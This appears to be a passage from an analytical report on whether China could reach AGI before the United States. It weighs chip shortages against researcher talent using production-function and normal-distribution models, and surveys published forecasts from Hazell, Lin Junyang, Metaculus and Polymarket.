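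Chinese companies are therefore buying more domestic chips. Alibaba plans to spend about 70% of its chip budget on them, according to 聯合新聞網, and its subsidiary T-Head makes a chip that can train and run models. ByteDance is also giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget. The main difficulty is making enough of them. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang said that production capacity was the only real bottleneck for domestic AI chips, and that within a year people would stop thinking the chips' software was poor. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the text with a warning that software had transcribed it and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. According to its summary, Huawei had provided 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips so that DeepSeek could adapt its models to them.

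If China builds 15% to 20% as much new computing power as the United States, as Rhodium estimates, it gets roughly 13% to 17% of what the two build together. China's share of the chips already running is probably smaller, since American companies outspent Chinese ones by about ten to one in 2025. In January 2026, before most of this year's spending, Lin Junyang estimated that the American advantage was 10- to 100-fold. Even the low end of that range may now be too high for new construction.

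However, each country's chips are divided among several laboratories. Liang complained in the same meeting that China has far too many companies building foundation models, while the United States has perhaps three. Suppose China has a sixth of America's compute and divides it equally among eight laboratories, while America divides its own equally among three. Each Chinese laboratory then has about a sixteenth as much compute as each American one. Liang expects the Chinese field to shrink to three or four laboratories, and with four, each would have about an eighth as much. Mergers could therefore double the compute of the leading Chinese laboratories without any new chips.

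### What insiders blame

In 2024, Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later, Reuters reported, he told investors that computing power was the biggest constraint and that the main gap with the United States was in resources, not technical know-how. According to the leaked text, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. Liang added that the talent gap was mostly a result of the chip shortage, because researchers without chips get fewer chances to experiment. He described his staff as a random group of ordinary people.

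The laboratories that Lambert and his fellow visitors toured in spring 2026 likewise said that limited access to Nvidia chips was holding them back. In Shao's podcast interview after the trip, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, the host said these were tiny organisations of 100 to 200 people at most, short of capital as well as compute.

Liang's own remarks show how hard it is to separate the shortages. Stan quotes him as saying "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models", which suggests that money is the problem. In The Low Down's English version of the leaked meeting, *Full Transcript of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng’s Fundraising Meeting*, he says that high-quality data labelling costs as much in China as in America and that DeepSeek can't afford it on the American scale, so half of its core researchers were working on it. If that is accurate, DeepSeek was using some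 of China's best talent to make up for a shortage of money. A few answers later, though, he says that time limited this work more than capital did.

In a 2024 interview that MR Online published in English, Liang estimated that the best Chinese models needed twice the compute and twice the data of the best foreign ones to get the same results, or four times the resources overall. This was partly a gap in know-how, which more chips wouldn't have fixed. By May 2026 an investor was asking him about his claim that Chinese models had become more efficient than foreign ones. If Liang was right both times, Chinese laboratories caught up in this know-how within two years, though he was judging his own industry.

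In spring 2024 the Chinese science platform The Intellectual held a panel on AI in Beijing, which ChinaTalk translated. According to Language Log's *An assessment of AI in China*, the three panellists agreed that China most needed to develop talent, that quality mattered more than quantity, and that the country should build up the wider AI ecosystem. Language Log complained that they offered no workable way to do so and avoided mentioning political constraints.

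The panel met before DeepSeek released V2, so its members had seen much less of what Chinese laboratories could do. Liang told his investors that a shortage of talent is normal in a young industry, usually disappears in two or three years, and had already eased greatly in AI. He compared it to the shortage of people who could build websites in the early days of the internet. The comparison works for trained engineers but less well for people who can find a new approach to AI, since nobody knows how to train such people in two years.

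Liang also had good reason to emphasise resources, because he was talking to people who were giving him money, and money can buy chips and data but not a different research culture. The leaders who told Lambert privately that they doubted China would open new fields blamed its education system. The laboratories may therefore have blamed chips for their difficulty keeping up with others and schooling for their difficulty opening new fields, and both explanations could be right.

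### A formula for chips and talent

A standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, makes it possible to ask how much weak researchers would cost a country that is also short of chips:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is progress, K is compute, and L is the number of researchers weighted by their quality. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to researchers. How easily one can replace the other depends on ρ, and is usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, compute and researchers are complements, like stoves and cooks, and a shortage of one makes the other much less useful. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

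Give the rival one unit of each, so that its progress is also 1. Set a at 0.5, and give China the same researchers but a tenth of the compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and China's progress is

1 / (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/1) = 0.182

If its researchers were only half as good, the last term would become 0.5/0.5 and progress would fall to 0.167, a loss of about 8%. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and progress is

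(0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √1)² = 0.433

Halving the researchers' quality now reduces it to 0.262, a loss of about 40%.

| Elasticity | China's progress (rival = 1) | Effect of halving researcher quality | Effect of doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −8% | +83% |
| 1 | 0.32 | −29% | +41% |
| 2 | 0.43 | −40% | +21% |

The argument that the quality of its engineers holds China back therefore works only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is high. If it is low, China is far behind because of its chips, and the quality of its researchers hardly matters. But a high elasticity would also let China make up for its lack of chips with more researchers. With a tenth of its rival's compute and an elasticity of 2, China could match the rival if it had 2.8 times as many equally good researchers. At an elasticity of 1 it would need ten times as many. At 0.5 no number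 would be enough, because China's progress could never exceed a fifth of the rival's.

A better supply of chips would also change how much talent matters. If China had a fifth of its rival's compute instead of a tenth, halving the quality of its researchers would reduce its output by 14% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 36% at 2. So if chips and researchers are complements, talent matters more as China's chip shortage eases.

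The formula treats two researchers of half the quality as equal to one good one. That is reasonable for speeding up training code or cleaning data. But people who doubt China's originality would dispute it, since they think a hundred competent engineers might never find what one exceptional person would. The value of *a* is also arbitrary. The example shows what the argument depends on, but it can't predict how far behind China will be.

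### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as wages rose and computing got cheaper between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses 2% more compute per employee when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is 2.

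Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes. For the second, they measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model, rather than by the number of calculations. This gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

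The two results differ because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the best model needs 100 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more calculations as the price fell, which suggests that computing can substitute for staff. But they also kept paying for large experiments as these became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The right measure depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the data can't show.

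The estimates are also fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They say their robustness checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line between substitutes and complements. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of training, but they are hard to reconcile. An error in the assumed ratio could affect the result if the true ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

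An even bigger problem for the question of Chinese talent is that Whitfill and Wu counted employees without weighting them by quality, and their headcounts include people who do no research. Their estimates therefore can't show how having less able people affects a laboratory, though they might show the effect of having fewer people.

Later work hasn't resolved the matter. Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive in a paper they co-wrote with Cunningham. They suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, but deliberately leaves out compute for experiments.

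If laboratories need experiments near the size of their best models, the lower elasticity is closer to the truth, and China's chip shortage makes the quality of its engineers a minor issue. DeepSeek did well with few chips in 2024, which seems to support a higher elasticity. But DeepSeek was following others, and the elasticity may well be higher for followers than for leaders, because followers can skip experiments that have failed elsewhere.

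### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that humans do the research, but by late 2026 AI systems were doing part of it. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The company's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

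None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people are often wrong about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also report that models beat humans given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but usually fail at complex debugging.

They then estimate whether AI could already keep speeding up its own development without more staff or chips. In the past, training efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort in turn, which means raising it by about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that each point actually raises effort by 9%, so tripling efficiency less than doubles effort, and each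 round is weaker than the last. They are very uncertain about the 9% figure and think it has been rising.

Even a modest speed-up could change the value of human talent. Whitfill and Wu write the labour available for research, once an AI system can fully replace a researcher, as

L = H + AK/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute for running AI systems, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Suppose that an American and a Chinese laboratory each employ 1,000 people, and that the American one can also run 10,000 AI researchers and the Chinese one 1,000. The laboratories are equal in people, but the American one has 11,000 researchers in all and the Chinese one 2,000. If the Chinese staff were only half as good, the Chinese total would fall to 1,500, a loss of a quarter instead of a half. Compute would now count twice,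 since the laboratory needs it both for experiments and for the researchers who design them.

This depends on AI being able to do the whole job. If it could write code and run experiments but not judge which ideas were worth trying, a laboratory would soon have more experiments than its people could direct, and those with good judgement would become more valuable. Liang doesn't expect this. He told investors that current systems have perfectly good taste and intuition and only lack the ability to keep learning. DeepSeek now wants each new model to be useful first of all to its own researchers, so they can build the next one faster.

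People would still matter for improving A, the efficiency of the algorithms, and Chinese laboratories have done some of their best work on this. But a laboratory with more chips would benefit more from each improvement. If a researcher in Hangzhou found a way to double A and published it, the Chinese laboratory in the example would gain 1,000 AI researchers and the American one would gain 10,000.

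## Estimates of the chance that China reaches AGI first

Hardly anyone has published a probability that China will reach AGI before the United States. Most quoted figures are estimates for related questions, such as which company will lead around 2030 or whose model will top a ranking at the end of the year, and few depend on how good Chinese engineers are.

### An assessment from 2023

Hazell (2023) was 60% confident that China was overhyped as an AI superpower, and 70% confident that the United States was "much more likely" to create transformative AI first, especially if it arrived within 5 to 15 years. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He posted these estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2023, in *Assessing China's importance as an AI superpower*, and described his research as a relatively shallow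 dive.

As a commenter pointed out, the second figure, 70%, is Hazell's confidence in a vague statement, so it doesn't imply a 30% chance for China. Hazell agreed that he could have put it more clearly. Suppose "much more likely" meant a 90% chance, and that each country had a 50% chance if he was wrong. America's chance would then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, leaving 22% for China. Other assumptions would give different results.

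Hazell did not think Chinese engineers were weak. He thought China's biggest hurdles probably included chips and other countries attracting its best researchers, and that Chinese-born scientists tended to return at low rates. He also listed events that would make him rate China's chances higher, and enough time has passed to check whether they happened.

One was that China would become able to follow the West closely. It now does, with a lag of roughly half a year. Hazell had expected second place to be a year or two behind, and was 80% confident that the gap would grow. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 and its partners in AI models, which seems generous given the measured lag.

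Hazell said a cutting-edge algorithmic or architectural discovery from China would be particularly interesting. David Krueger replied that China had already produced one in 2015, residual networks. DeepSeek has since introduced latent attention and GRPO. Moonshot also claims that Kimi Linear, an attention mechanism designed to use less compute, beats full attention on long tasks while running 6 to 10 times faster, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these would meet Hazell's standard, but the kind of discovery he described has at least partly happened.

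Researchers have not returned in the way he described. Most of those at American institutions in 2019 were still there six years later, and few foreigners have moved to China. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, which seems to conflict with Damien Ma's view that pay in the two countries is now fairly close. But China has still gained researchers, because more of its graduates stay in the country. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Those figures cover people from all countries, but they are consistent with more Chinese graduates staying in China.

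Hazell's conditions about resources have mostly not been met. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues still rated semiconductors as dominated by the G7 and its partners. Chinese AI products have not made their developers richer than American developers. China also has not gained the data advantage that Hazell thought possible. Qian notes that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. It is still unclear whether two of Hazell's other conditions hold: that transformative AI needs less compute than people thought, and that being first matters less.

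So Hazell's list gives him more reason to revise his view of China's researchers than his view of its chips.

### Growth and the rule of law

*China-AI forecasts*, a LessWrong post written no earlier than late 2023, calls a meaningful Chinese challenge "very unlikely" without significant political reforms, which its author doesn't expect while Xi Jinping is alive. The post gives no percentage.

The post's argument is based on national income. A poor country can grow by moving people into cities and building factories with existing technology. To become rich, it has to develop technology near the frontier, which requires new firms that can challenge established ones. Rulers hinder this when they protect monopolies or punish successful entrepreneurs, and the post gives the treatment of Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, as an example. Of the 53 rich countries and territories in the post's count, which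 excludes oil states and microstates, only two are not democracies, and all have the rule of law. If China does become rich, the post's forecast is that it will compete for leadership in AI.

This forecast needs no assumption about the quality of engineers. It is the institutional version of the sceptical claim, applied to the whole economy.

National averages are a weak guide to what a few companies can do, though. One commenter pointed out that China's eight coastal provinces and municipalities have 480 million people and an average income of about $18,000, close to the level of the poorer rich countries. The commenter also thought a lack of vision about AGI was holding Chinese companies back, as well as censorship and shortages of chips and capital. Since then, several Chinese laboratories have come within months of the frontier without the reforms that the post described as necessary.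 Their progress suggests that China can mount a serious challenge, but not that it will reach AGI first.

Another commenter objected that slow growth matters only if AGI is decades away. If an American laboratory built AGI soon, the commenter expected China to follow within about a year, or in two to four years if it lacked the key ideas. The commenter reasoned that the winning training run might use only 5% of America's AI compute. With a tenth of America's total, China could still assemble twice the compute that run needed once it knew the method.

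*Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) argues that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will stop China from leading an industrial revolution based on AI. A country could fail at that and still build AGI first, so the argument is only weak evidence about China's chance of doing so.

### Lin's 20%

The most quoted estimate is 20%, given by Alibaba's Lin Junyang at the panel in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, the moderator asked for the probability that "the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years, or between early 2029 and early 2031. Lin gave the figure when pressed for one, and added that even this was very optimistic.

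News reports changed Lin's 20% estimate slightly. Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) described the estimate as the odds of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". The change in the number hardly matters. The added phrase about breakthroughs matters more, because the moderator asked only who would lead, and a company can take the lead by executing someone else's idea better. The moderator did not mention AGI in the question either.

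Lin called it a dangerous question and said speakers at such an event aren't supposed to pour cold water on things, so his private estimate may have been lower. He based his estimate mainly on compute. He thought Americans took risks more readily but that younger Chinese researchers were catching up. He also said that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers had asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time it takes to develop a chip. He told them he didn't even know whether he would still be at the company. Models were still transformers three years later, and he regrets not having pushed the designers harder.

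Yao Shunyu of Tencent answered the same question with "quite high" but gave no number. He attributed China's reluctance to bet on new paradigms partly to a later start, since OpenAI began this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. Lin and Yao disagreed about the odds but described the talent similarly.

### Markets and surveys

Forecasting sites ask more directly who will be first. In November 2025, 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. That leaves 26% for everyone else, including Meta and xAI, so the forecasters' figure for all Chinese developers together must have been below 26%, perhaps much lower.

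Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 8% on 20 May 2026. "Best" means the highest score on Arena, so the market forecasts a popularity ranking on one date. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, a prediction still unsettled by July 2026. Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, a tiny market, gave the United States a 38% chance and China 22% in November 2025. The question was which country will first have economic growth above 30% a year, which probably depends on factories and adoption as much as on invention.

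Expert surveys are less helpful for estimating China's chance. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, mostly from foreign-policy specialists in North America. They asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, not who would lead. About 46% expected the ability to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens.

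| Date | Source | Question | Answer | View of Chinese talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hazell | Is the US much more likely to create transformative AI first? | 70% confident | The best people leave and rarely return |
| Late 2023 or after | *China-AI forecasts* | Can China mount a serious challenge without political reform? | "Very unlikely" | None needed; institutions are the limit |
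| November 2025 | Metaculus | Who will develop the first AGI? | Under 26% for all Chinese developers | None stated |
| November 2025 | Manifold | Which country will first grow by over 30% a year? | China 22%, US 38% | None stated |
| January 2026 | Lin | Will the leading AI company be Chinese in three to five years? | 20% | Willingness to take risks is low but rising |
| January 2026 | Yao | Same question | "Quite high" | Many strong people, too few risk-takers |
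| May 2026 | Polymarket | Will a Chinese model lead on Arena at the end of the year? | 8% | None stated |

Averaging these answers would be a mistake because they are about different events. None of the people who gave them said how much the odds would change if Chinese researchers were better, and the sceptical argument depends on that.

### How much better talent could change the odds

A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose China's expected arrival at AGI is L months after America's, and the difference between the two arrival times follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of s months. China is first if the difference turns out to be below zero, and the chance of that is

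Φ(−L/s)

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. Take L = 6, close to the measured lag, and s = 12. China's chance is then Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. Now suppose weaker talent explains a third of the lag. That share is invented, since nobody has measured it. Removing it gives L = 4, and the chance rises to about 37%.

| Standard deviation of the difference, s | Chance with L = 6 | Chance with L = 4 | Gain in percentage points |
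|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 9% | 7 |
| 6 months | 16% | 25% | 9 |
| 12 months | 31% | 37% | 6 |
| 24 months | 40% | 43% | 3 |

The same improvement in talent raises China's chance by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on s, the uncertainty in the race. If s is large, luck mostly determines the outcome and two months make little difference. If s is very small, the improvement roughly quadruples China's slim chance, but China is still almost certain to lose.

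Lin's 20% corresponds to a lag of 0.84 standard deviations. If his question is a reasonable proxy for reaching AGI first, removing a third of that lag would raise his estimate to about 29%.

Nobody knows s, and uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a poor guide to it. In July 2026 Metaculus put the first general AI system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. But much of that uncertainty, such as whether current methods are enough, affects both countries alike and cancels out in the difference. If each country's arrival date has a standard deviation of five years and the correlation between the two dates is r, then

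s = 60 × √(2(1 − r))

A correlation of 0.98 between the two countries' progress gives s = 12 months. Lowering it to 0.9 gives s = 27 months and raises China's chance to 41%, even with the full six-month lag. A small change in the correlation therefore affects China's chance more than shortening the lag by a third.

Skill and risk-taking, which sceptics often treat together, affect different parts of the formula. More skilful engineers would mainly shorten the average lag, L. Researchers who take bigger risks might leave L unchanged but increase s, because some of their bets would fail badly and a few might bring huge advances. If L and s are both 6 months, China's chance is 16%. Raising s to 12 months increases it to 31%, while cutting L to 4 months increases it to 25%. The lack of risk-taking that Yao complains about could therefore matter more to the side that is behind than any shortage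 of skill.

Policy could outweigh both. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop China from evading export controls and distilling American models. This lead wouldn't depend on Chinese researchers getting any worse. With s = 12, a 12-month lag gives China a 16% chance and a 24-month lag about 2%. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from these measures, so it may overestimate their effect.

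The calculation has a flaw that supports the sceptics' case. A normal curve always gives the country behind some chance of arriving first, but a laboratory that only reproduces what others have shown has none, because it can't finish before there is something to reproduce. Better engineers might cut its delay from six months to one, but it would still come second. The percentages in the table therefore apply only if Chinese laboratories are also searching for their own route to AGI. Even if L fell to zero, the formula would give China no more than a 50% chance, and a higher chance would require its laboratories to be faster than the American ones.

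The 31% estimate also assumes that both countries are trying to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to race "along other axes of progress". If there were only an even chance that any Chinese laboratory would make a serious attempt at AGI, the estimate would fall to about 15%, and the gain from better talent would halve to 3 points. An even chance is probably too low for the companies that matter most. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on developing AGI.
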